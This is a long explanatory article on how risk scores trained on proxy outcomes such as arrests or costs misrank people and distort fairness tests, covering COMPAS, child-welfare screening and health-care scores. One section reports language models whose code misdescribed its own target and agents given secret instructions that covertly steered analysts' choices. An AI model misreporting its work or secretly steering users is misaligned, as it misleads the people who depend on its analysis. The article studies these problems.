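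Anyone checking the tool against past records would count its prediction about Terrell as correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of reoffending if they stay out of prison, and that prison raises it to 45%. A worthless tool labels the first group high risk, and judges imprison everyone in that group and no one in the other. About 45 people in the high-risk group and 30 in the other will reoffend, so the tool will seem to work. Judges can produce the same pattern without a tool. If they once imprisoned men more readily because they wrongly believed men were more likely to reoffend, prison could have raised men's reoffending rate, and a developer using those records would find that being male predicts reoffending.

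Khosrowi and van Basshuysen present this as a possibility and do not identify a real case like Terrell's. They cite research suggesting that time in prison can increase reoffending, and they use Eric Loomis's case to show that scores can affect sentences. A Wisconsin judge mentioned Loomis's COMPAS scores when ruling out probation. The court later maintained that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the scores. They argue that the better test is whether the court would have imposed the same sentence if the scores had been different.

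In Allegheny County, investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can influence their decision to seek a removal only indirectly. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and investigators can find grounds for removal only in families they investigate. The size of this effect depends on how closely screeners follow the score. During the tool's first year, a glitch made it display some wrong scores, and screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the displayed ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. Workers who respond this way limit both the harm from a self-fulfilling score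 and the benefit of an accurate one.

### Language models and the choice of target

Analysts now use language models for much of this work, and the models must choose which records to train on when the instructions don't specify them. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a prediction problem, a list of the variables and ten sample rows, and asked for code. The problems concerned re-referral in child welfare, costs in health care and earnings in employment, and in each case a past intervention had affected the recorded outcome. They varied the instructions and collected 9,240 responses. They counted a response as correct if its code used an accepted method for estimating the outcome without intervention, such as training on untreated cases.

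| Instructions | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | First six | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | First six | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method all stated | First six | 99% | 100% | 99% |
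| Target, assumption and method all stated | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, which the researchers tested in September 2026, can evidently solve the problem once someone points it out. Their better results on the employment data may come from familiarity, since those data are a standard example in research on cause and effect. Without a hint, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned in the explanation that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but did not correct for this in the code. Most of those responses also included a warning that the code did not predict what the risk would be without intervention. This failure is less serious than the table suggests, because the prompt did not specify which risk the analyst wanted. However, an analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would still get the wrong ranking.

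The first six models described their work less accurately. When the prompt described the setting, about 8% of their responses either claimed to estimate the intended outcome when the code did not, or misdescribed the code in some other way. When the prompt simply told the newer models to train on untreated cases, they always did, but only 21% of their responses named any assumption the method requires. The health care problem also kept cost as its outcome, so even a correct answer would predict costs without the programme rather than illness.

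Zhang and Coston used a language model to grade the responses and did not run the code, but its grades matched a human check of the code in 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. The child-welfare and health records were synthetic, so the percentages might differ with an agency's real records.

An analyst could catch a badly chosen target, but may not try. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized experiment at Anthropic by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had secret instructions to favour particular choices. The analysts picked the outcome measure their agent favoured 92% of the time. Across all the choices studied, which also covered comparison methods, target populations and weighting, they picked the favoured option 86% of the time. The researchers assigned the favoured options at random, so the merits of those options can't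 explain why the analysts picked them so often.

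## How errors in the proxy pass into the score

With enough records and a flexible enough method, a model trained on arrests comes close to P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that police arrest a person with features X during the follow-up period. A judge wants P(Y* = 1 | X), the probability that the person reoffends. Two error rates separate them. The detection rate, d(X), is here the probability that someone who reoffends has at least one arrest. The rate of false records, f(X), is the probability that someone who does not reoffend has an arrest anyway. Every recorded event is either true or false, so

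P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) d(X) + (1 − P(Y* = 1 | X)) f(X)

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people with the same features reoffend, and that police arrest half of those 400 and wrongly arrest 2% of the other 600. The files will then contain arrests for 200 + 12 = 212 people, so the recorded risk will be 21.2% when the true risk is 40%.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive an equivalent formula and solve it for the true risk:

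P(Y* = 1 | X) = (P(Y = 1 | X) − f(X)) / (d(X) − f(X))

With the numbers above, (0.212 − 0.02) / (0.5 − 0.02) gives back 40%. The calculation only works if d is larger than f. If they were equal, police would arrest reoffenders and everyone else equally often, and arrest records would contain no information about reoffending. The calculation also requires d and f for each kind of person, and arrest records contain neither.

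### When only the level is wrong

The mildest case is a constant detection rate with no false records. If police catch half of all reoffenders whatever their features, true risks of 40%, 30% and 10% become recorded risks of 20%, 15% and 5%. The recorded risks are too low, but their order is right. An agency that gives 100 places to the people with the highest scores would choose the same people if the records were perfect.

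If only half of outcomes are detected, an agency that uses a fixed cut-off can misclassify people. For example, if a court treats 20% as high risk, a person with a true risk of 30% would score 15% and fall below the line. Someone who knew the detection rate could correct for this by halving the cut-off.

A constant rate of false records also leaves the order intact, because the recorded risk becomes f + (d − f) × true risk, which still rises with the true risk. But when the event is rare, false records can outnumber true ones. With a true risk of 1%, a detection rate (d) of 50% and a false-record rate (f) of 2%, the recorded risk is 0.5% + 1.98%, or about 2.5%, and four in five of the recorded events never happened. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers the same arithmetic in content moderation, notes that the error from false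 records grows in proportion to f divided by the true rate. At these error rates, the records overstate any true risk below about 4% and understate any above it.

Constant under-detection also makes a score look worse than it is. In the first section's invented table of 1,000 defendants, the score had an AUC of 0.71 for arrest. If police caught exactly three in four reoffenders at every score level, then 400 people reoffended and the AUC for reoffending is 0.75. Testing the score against arrests counts the 100 undetected reoffenders as people who did not reoffend, which lowers the AUC because the score ranks many of them highly.

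Comparisons between models are safer when errors occur at a constant rate, but the result depends on the measure. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) simulated 100 scoring methods of varying quality with such errors. Ranking the methods by AUC gave the same order on faulty records as on correct ones, but ranking them by logistic loss, which many training methods minimize, did not reliably do so.

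### When the order changes

Now let the detection rate differ between two groups, still with no false records.

| | True risk | Detection rate | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Group B | 30% | 80% | 24% |

A model trained on these records will rank group B as riskier because it has the higher arrest rate, even though group A has the higher true risk. Arrest records reverse the true order whenever the ratio of the detection rates (here 80/50 = 1.6) exceeds the ratio of the true risks (40/30 = 1.33). Police in Memphis made arrests in about half as large a share of simple assaults as police in Nashville did. If each offender commits one such assault, a man in Memphis must have slightly more than twice the risk of a man in Nashville before arrest records rank him higher.

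In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) study records that miss some true cases but include no false ones. They write that most existing methods assume a constant detection rate, an assumption that real data often violate. For example, blocklists used in computer security mostly contain well-known kinds of attack, and doctors mostly diagnose diseases they understand well.

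The order of risk can stay the same even when the detection rate varies. If police are better at catching the people who are most likely to reoffend, arrest records exaggerate the differences in risk without reversing them. Menon and colleagues prove that the order stays the same under three conditions. The error rates must depend only on a person's place in the true order of risk. They must be highest where the true risk is near 50%. And the rate of missed events minus the rate of false records must never increase as the risk increases.

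These conditions suit a person sorting handwritten digits, who makes most mistakes on the ambiguous ones, but they suit arrests badly. Whether police catch an offender depends on the city and on whether the victim knew him, and both can differ between people with the same risk. Medicine has a similar problem: when doctors test some patients less than others, equally ill patients have different chances of a recorded diagnosis. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) identifies this unequal testing as a source of label bias.

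A cut-off of 50% is unusually robust to errors in the record. If a record is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and wrong less than half the time, a true risk above 50% always produces a recorded risk above 50%, even if the error rate varies from person to person. Menon and colleagues show that no other cut-off has this property. Arrest records do not meet the condition, since police miss far more offenders than they wrongly arrest. If police detect half of offenders, a true risk of 80% appears as a recorded risk of 40%, which is below the cut-off.

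### Random and systematic error

For quantities on a scale, such as cost and severity of illness, one kind of error is almost harmless. Suppose that the proxy equals the construct plus random noise, unrelated to the patient's features or to how ill he is. The correlation between the score and the proxy is then the product of two others:

corr(S, Y) = corr(S, Y*) × corr(Y*, Y)

If the score correlates at 0.5 with the proxy, and the proxy correlates at 0.6 with the construct, the score's correlation with the construct is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The score cannot predict the noise in the proxy, so that noise lowers the score's correlation with the proxy but not with the construct.

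Yes-or-no records cannot have exactly this kind of error, because their errors always depend on the truth. If someone reoffended, the record can only err by showing no event, and if they did not, it can only err by showing one. That is why missing half the reoffenders at random halved every risk in the earlier example. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a more general warning by Gruber and others that training on faulty labels produces systematic bias even when individual errors follow no pattern.

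Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work out what happens in linear regression when the errors do follow a pattern. Let β be the amount by which the construct rises with each unit of a feature X, and suppose the error in the proxy is

Y − Y* = αX + γY* + noise

A regression fitted to the proxy then gives X a slope of (1 + γ)β + α instead of β. Suppose need for care rises by 2 units with each step on a poverty scale, but poorer patients get less care for the same need, so recorded care falls short of need by a further 3 units at each step. Then β = 2, α = −3 and γ = 0, so the fitted slope is −1, and the model gives poorer patients lower scores although they need more care. The average squared error in predicting need rises by at least (α + γβ)² times the variance of X, which is 9 times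 the variance in this example.

Studies of real data suggest that developers should expect this kind of error. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) argues from several lines of research that errors in recorded outcomes are often systematic.

### How far a score can drift from its construct

A score that predicts arrest may not predict offending, even when arrest and offending are correlated. In the first section's extreme example, where scores reflected only the chance of getting caught, the score correlates at 0.38 with arrest and arrest correlates at 0.53 with reoffending, but the correlation between the score and reoffending is zero.

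The same thing happens in baseball. Good Morning America repeats an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among regular batters for the New York Yankees, players with more triples tended to have more hits, and players with more hits tended to have more home runs, but players with more triples tended to have fewer home runs.

The possible range follows from a short calculation. Rescale S, Y and Y* so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let a be the correlation between the score and the proxy, and b the correlation between the proxy and the construct. Then split the score and the construct each into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that has no correlation with it:

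S = aY + √(1 − a²) U

Y* = bY + √(1 − b²) V

The remainders U and V also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiply the two equations and take the average. The terms that pair Y with a remainder average zero, which leaves

corr(S, Y*) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × corr(U, V)

Since corr(U, V) is between −1 and 1, the answer is within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, that is 0.30 ± 0.69, or from −0.39 to 0.99.

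The LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive* derives the bounds this way and proves that variables can reach either one. *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009) derives the same bounds from the rule that a correlation matrix cannot have a negative determinant.

U is the part of the score that arrests do not explain, and V is the part of offending that arrests do not explain. The arrest files contain no information about how U and V are related, so an analyst has to make an assumption. If U and V are uncorrelated, the correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.30 between the score and offending. The LessWrong post calculates the same value as the average over all variables with these two correlations. If the proxy is the construct plus independent noise, the score's correlation with offending is 0.83. An analyst's judgment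 of the tool therefore depends heavily on which assumption they make.

Statisticians face this problem whenever they combine two surveys that asked different people different questions. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) describes two ways to link the answers. One assumes that the answers are unrelated once the analyst accounts for the variables that both surveys recorded, which resembles the assumption behind 0.30. The other uses an instrumental variable, which is related to one answer only through the other. The score serves as the instrumental variable in the calculation behind 0.83, because it is related to the proxy only through the construct.

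The possible range for the score's correlation with the construct narrows as the score's correlation with the proxy (a) or the proxy's correlation with the construct (b) gets stronger. When a is 0.5, raising b from 0.6 to 0.9 narrows the range to between 0.07 and 0.83. The score's correlation with the construct is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, so when a is 0.5, b must be above 0.87. In the invented table, a is 0.38, so b would have to exceed 0.93.

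The form of the data can also narrow the range of possible correlations between the score and the construct. Suppose the score, the proxy and the construct are all yes-or-no variables, and each divides people in half. Correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 then mean that the score matches the proxy for 75% of people and the proxy matches the construct for 80%. The score must therefore match the construct for between 55% and 95% of people, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.10 and 0.90. This range is still wide, but it excludes negative values.

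Otherwise, narrowing the range requires information from outside the usual records. An agency could measure the construct for a small random sample and compare it directly with the scores. It could also find out why the proxy is wrong, which might show that the errors are unrelated to the features in the score. Even b is usually a guess, because calculating it requires data on the construct.

### Why larger samples do not help

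Even an infinite number of arrest records would not narrow the range from −0.39 to 0.99, because more records reduce only the uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample. Statisticians distinguish this uncertainty from identification, which concerns what an analyst could learn from unlimited data of a given kind. *Minimal inference from incomplete 2x2-tables* (2018) stresses the difference for tables with missing entries.

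Suppose the true risk in a group is 30% and the recorded risk is 24%. With 100 records, the usual 95% interval runs from about 16% to 32%, which includes the true risk. With 10,000 records, the interval runs from about 23% to 25%, which excludes it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) cites a proof by Battaglia and others that, in regressions on variables labelled by AI, the bias from wrong labels does not shrink as the sample grows, while the standard error does.

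A larger sample can also make a wrong ranking more certain. With 100 records from each of groups A and B above, the correct order, with A ahead, would appear by chance roughly one time in five. With 10,000 records from each, the correct order would almost never appear.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, found a similar effect in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. When 2.3 million people reported whether they planned to vote for Donald Trump, their answers were about as accurate as those of a true random sample of 400, because willingness to report was very slightly related to how people planned to vote. Meng writes, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". He studied bias in who answers, but systematic errors in the answers have the same effect.

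If enough labels are wrong, a model can be nearly useless no matter how many records it is trained on. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) took several datasets and changed the outcomes of a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases from positive to negative. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, is 0.5 for random guessing. On COMPAS data, with groups defined by race, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 with no outcomes changed and 0.68 with 20% changed, so moderate errors did no visible damage. Its balanced accuracy fell to 0.58 with 80% changed and 0.55 with all of them changed.

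Large samples average out random noise and let a model use more features and learn finer distinctions between people. But if the detection rate differs between neighbourhoods, the model also learns to distinguish people by how likely they are to be caught.

### When an extra feature does harm

Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding a feature to a model can make its risk scores worse when the target is a proxy. Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. They should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with the proxy and the construct have opposite signs.

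The proof compares two models, both trained on the proxy. The simple model uses the features X and predicts S₁ = E[Y | X]. The complex model adds a feature Z and predicts S₂ = E[Y | X, Z]. Let D = S₂ − S₁ be the change that Z makes to a person's score. Expanding the squares gives the change in average squared error on the construct:

E[(S₂ − Y*)²] − E[(S₁ − Y*)²] = E[D²] + 2E[D S₁] − 2E[D Y*]

Among people with the same X, the simple score S₁ is the same for everyone, and the changes D average zero, because S₁ is the average of S₂ over those people. The middle term is therefore zero, and what remains is

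change in error = E[D²] − 2E[D Y*]

The first term cannot be negative. If D is negatively correlated with the construct among people with the same X, the second term increases the error as well, so the complex model is worse. It is also worse if the correlation is zero, provided that Z changes anyone's score. When the complex score is linear in Z, D equals c(Z − E[Z | X]), where c, the weight on Z, has the same sign as Z's correlation with the proxy. If Z's correlation with the construct has the opposite sign, Z therefore moves scores in the wrong direction.

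The equation also shows that opposite signs are sufficient for harm but not necessary. Let c* be the weight Z would get in a model trained on the construct, with both outcomes on the same scale and both models linear in Z. The change in error is proportional to c(c − 2c*). If c is positive, adding Z increases the error whenever c* is less than half of c. A feature can therefore be a real sign of risk and still make the score worse, because the proxy gives it too much weight.

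If the proxy were perfect, c* would equal c and the extra feature could only help. A proof in the paper's supplement shows that the same holds when the proxy differs from the construct only by noise independent of the features. In both cases, the usual advice to include every available feature is sound.

### Policing and neighbourhood

Suppose two men each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for 40% of offences where the first man lives and 20% where the second lives, so we can estimate that the first has committed about five offences and the second about ten. If people in both places commit six offences on average, and a man's offending tends to move halfway back to that average in the next period, the first man will commit about 5.5 offences and the second about 8. The expected number of arrests is then 2.2 for the first man (5.5 × 0.4) and 1.6 for the second (8 × 0.2). A model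 that includes location as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first man and so rank him as the greater risk, even though he is likely to commit fewer offences.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel express this idea as linear equations with five standardized quantities: the level of policing in a neighbourhood, past and future criminal behaviour, and arrests in each period. Policing and behaviour each have an effect of 0.4 on arrests, and the link between past and future behaviour also has a strength of 0.4. The table below gives the average squared errors that follow from these equations when the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1.00.

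| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on arrests, without neighbourhood | 0.22 | not used | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Trained on arrests, with neighbourhood | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Trained on behaviour, with neighbourhood | 0.19 | −0.08 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

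Adding neighbourhood to the model trained on arrests reduces its error in predicting arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but makes it worse at predicting behaviour than giving everyone the same score. Neighbourhood gets a weight of 0.37 when the model is trained to predict arrests and −0.08 when it is trained to predict behaviour, so the theorem applies.

Real neighbourhoods may well affect behaviour. In these equations, the signs are opposite only while that effect is below about 0.09, but leaving out neighbourhood is still better until the effect reaches about 0.38, which is nearly as strong as the effect of policing on arrests. These thresholds depend on the other values, and nobody has measured any of them for a real city.

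### Evidence from two datasets

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel also tried the idea on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. Both models predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

The researchers simulated reoffending because nobody knew who had really reoffended. In the simulation, each person's chance of reoffending fell slightly with age, rose with past arrests, and changed by an amount set by a number ρ if the current arrest was in a heavily policed district. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if his current arrest was elsewhere. If it was in a heavily policed district, his chance is 21% when ρ is −1 and 67% when ρ is 1.

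They then varied ρ from −2 to 2. The models' AUCs for the simulated offences ranged from roughly 0.68 to 0.74, with the simple model doing better when ρ was negative and the complex model doing better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The exercise shows how much the decision to remove location depends on ρ, which can't be determined from arrest records. It does not show that removing location would improve an actual tool, because the offences were simulated, although the arrests were real.

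The health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released allow a better test because they include both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic variables but kept current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients. The individual records are synthetic, and the number of diagnosed diseases is itself a proxy. Even so, the result supports the rule without relying on an invented outcome.

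### What the rule requires a developer to assume

A developer can calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy from the data, but needs another source for the sign of its correlation with the construct. The relevant sign is the one among people who are alike on all the other features in the model. In the policing example, neighbourhood is uncorrelated with behaviour in the whole population, but negatively correlated with it among people with the same number of arrests. Knowing whether crime is higher in heavily policed areas is therefore not enough to decide whether to include location. That decision can also change when the developer adds or removes another feature.

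The opposite-signs rule also assumes that the score is linear in the feature, and it applies to squared error. The simulations suggest similar patterns for AUC, but the theorem does not guarantee them. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel advise developers to measure the construct for at least a small group if they can, and otherwise to test a wide range of plausible assumptions about it.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, object that the theorem gives no practical way to choose which features to drop. Removing one obvious feature may also achieve little if the others contain the same information. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as correct. They then created a biased target by adding a bonus to men's scores and subtracting the same amount, on average, from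 women's. They left explicit gender fields out of the models and represented the application documents as text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarize a text.

To measure the bias, language models were used to produce male and female versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. According to the formula, the scoring models should pass on 91% of the gap in the target, because the embeddings reveal gender almost perfectly. With a bonus of 1 point, the biased target favours men by 2 points, and training on it adds about 1.8 points to the male version of an application relative to the female one. A model trained on the original scores favoured the female version by 0.6 points, so the net advantage for men is about 1.2 points. In an alternative approach, language models scored each application on hundreds of criteria drawn up by experts, such as past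 coursework, and those scores were used as the features. This reduced the disparities and improved the measured quality of the students selected. Choosing the relevant criteria still requires a view of what makes a good student.

Mikhaeil and colleagues raise a different objection, that dropping a feature wastes information. In the policing example, neighbourhood helps to interpret an arrest record, since two arrests suggest five offences in one place and ten in the other. They show that when dropping a feature would improve accuracy, keeping it and modelling how offences turn into arrests improves accuracy further, provided that the developer knows enough about that process. In the table, the ideal weights reduce the error on behaviour only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.97. But the ideal model's error on arrests is 1.01, so a developer who tested it against arrest records, as is usual, would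 conclude that it was worse than giving everyone the same score.

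## What the misfit does to fairness measurements

Researchers usually test a risk tool for racial bias by comparing measures such as the false positive rate across groups. These tests rely on the same arrest records as any other evaluation of the tool. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a comparison based on arrests can show a bias that the tool doesn't have or hide one that it does.

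### The dispute over COMPAS

In the best-known test of this kind, *Machine Bias*, ProPublica reporters Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They then checked county records for a new arrest within two years. The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

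| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had not flagged, was higher for White defendants. The reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

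Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion. The company argued that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova calls this property predictive parity. Anthony Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's analysis, using regression to show that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rates of arrest.

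ProPublica and Northpointe calculated different rates from the same counts. ProPublica reported the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had flagged, and Northpointe reported the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. A judge who reads a score needs Northpointe's figure, but a defendant who will not be arrested again has more reason to care about ProPublica's, because it is his chance of being wrongly flagged. By Chouldechova's formula, if each flag added a year to a defendant's sentence, defendants with no new arrest would serve an average of 5.4 extra months if they were Black and 2.8 if they were White.

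Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. Chouldechova found that large gaps in the error rates remained at a higher cut-off, and also among defendants with short criminal records.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was not peculiar to COMPAS. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its N members with a new arrest. The tool flags Np(1 − FNR) of those people, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

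FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. For Black defendants in Broward County, this is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if COMPAS had its overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% for both Black and white defendants, their base rates of 51% and 39% would still produce false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

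Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. When base rates differ, a calibrated score can't have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and also the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that, except in trivial cases, no tool can satisfy every kind of fairness at once.

All sides in the dispute used rearrest to measure whether someone had reoffended. ProPublica took its definition of recidivism from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. One of ProPublica's examples was an 18-year-old who had received a high risk score after taking a child's bicycle and scooter. She had no new charges two years later, and the caption under her photograph said she "did not reoffend", but the records could show only that she had not been charged again.

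Chouldechova's formula holds arithmetically for any yes-or-no outcome, but the 51% and 39% she put into it are arrest rates. She acknowledged that biased data create problems for her argument. The figures are too high even as arrest rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the two-year rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the positive predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

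### A fair tool that looks unfair

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 300 of those 400 and 150 of the other 600, so it treats the groups identically. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and three quarters of those in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them, and they arrest nobody by mistake.

| | Reoffending, either group | Rearrest, group A | Rearrest, group B |
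|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 300 | 150 | 225 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 150 | 300 | 225 |
| PPV | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 37.5% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In group A, 150 flagged people reoffend without an arrest. They count as false positives because they have no arrest on record, along with the 150 flagged people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate becomes 300 out of the 800 people with no arrest, and the PPV falls to 150 out of 450. In group B, only 75 flagged people reoffend without an arrest, so both measures are less distorted.

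An auditor who had only the arrest records would conclude that the tool was unfair to group A on both ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures. But police arrest members of group B more often for the same behaviour. If the auditor closed the gaps by flagging fewer people in group A or more in group B, the tool would actually become unfair to group B.

Rearrest data can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose a tool flags 300 people in each group and leaves 700 unflagged. Police later arrest 120 of the flagged people and 60 of the others in each group, so every measure based on rearrest is equal. But with the same detection rates as before, 360 people reoffended in group A and only 240 in group B. The tool wrongly flagged 60 of the 640 non-reoffenders in group A (9%) and 140 of the 760 in group B (18%), so its false positive rate is about twice as high in the more heavily policed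 group.

Researchers can observe this effect where they have correct labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested software that outlines objects in pictures, after deliberately corrupting some of the outlines used as labels. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the accuracy gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when accuracy was measured against the corrupted outlines, but increased it from 5.5% to 17.0% when accuracy was measured against the correct ones.

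Faulty records can also make the tool itself less fair, because developers use those records to train it. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, wrongly recorded outcomes reduced fairness more than having too few records from the disadvantaged group did, and even a low rate of wrong records had a sizable effect.

### When passing the test means failing it

Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what a fairness test on a proxy can reveal about the true outcome. They study a test called sufficiency, which a score passes if people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in every group. (This is what Chouldechova means by calibration.)

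Reoffending causes arrest, so arrest is a downstream proxy. Mhasawade and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased if group membership makes no difference to the record among people with the same true outcome. If the proxy is unbiased, police detect the same share of offenders in both groups, so a score that fails a fairness test on rearrest must also fail it on reoffending.

Passing a fairness test on an unbiased proxy is weaker evidence than failing one, because the proxy may leave out too much. If only severe illness leads to hospital admission, a score could pass the test on admissions even though one group has far more mild illness than another at every score. Some proxies help cause the true outcome, as high blood pressure helps cause strokes. For these proxies the logic is reversed, and a score that passes on an unbiased proxy must also pass on the outcome.

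In the two-group example, arrest is a biased proxy because a reoffender's chance of arrest depends on his group. Suppose that, at some score, 30% of each group has a new arrest. The score passes the test on arrests, but if 50% of reoffenders are arrested in group A and 75% in group B, the true reoffending rates are 60% and 40%. A score that passes on a biased proxy therefore normally fails on the true outcome. The exception is when different errors cancel, which Mhasawade and colleagues exclude by assumption. Failing on a biased proxy shows little about whether the score would pass on the true outcome, since a score can fail on both.

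This undermines a common remedy for unfairness, which is to fit a separate model for each group or give the model each person's group. In the example, such a model would learn that flagged people in group A have fewer arrests than flagged people in group B. It would then lower group A's scores, although two thirds of the flagged people in each group reoffend. The hospital score was calibrated on cost but passed over sicker Black patients, which shows that equal calibration on a biased proxy can do harm.

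### Estimating the missing offences

Measuring how far arrest records distort a real comparison requires an estimate of the offences that police missed. Zilka and colleagues tried to do this with a simulation in Harris County, Texas. They calculated four scores for each person in a sample of 10,000 people with arrest records: the PSA's scores for any new arrest and for violent arrest, a Virginia pretrial score (VPRAI) and a British reconviction score (OGRS3). They then compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence.

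Next, Zilka and colleagues estimated the chance of arrest for each type of offence by age, sex and race. They used the self-report survey described earlier for drug offences and drink-driving, and a survey of victims for theft, assault, robbery and sexual offences. They then divided each group's arrests by its chance of arrest to estimate its number of offences, so 100 arrests at a 10% chance imply about 1,000 offences, 900 of them missing from the records. They added these missing offences to individual records at random, giving a higher chance to people with more arrests for the same offence. Finally, they matched people again, this time on all their offences, including the simulated ones.

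| Tool | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are percentages of each tool's range. Black people scored higher in every comparison, but a 7.1% gap is only about a third of a point on the PSA's 1-to-6 scale.

The direction of the change follows almost directly from the surveys. If police are less likely to arrest White people for some offences, a White person will tend to have fewer arrests than a Black person with the same estimated offending. All four tools count past arrests or convictions. The simulation adds an estimate of how much this difference affects the tools' scores.

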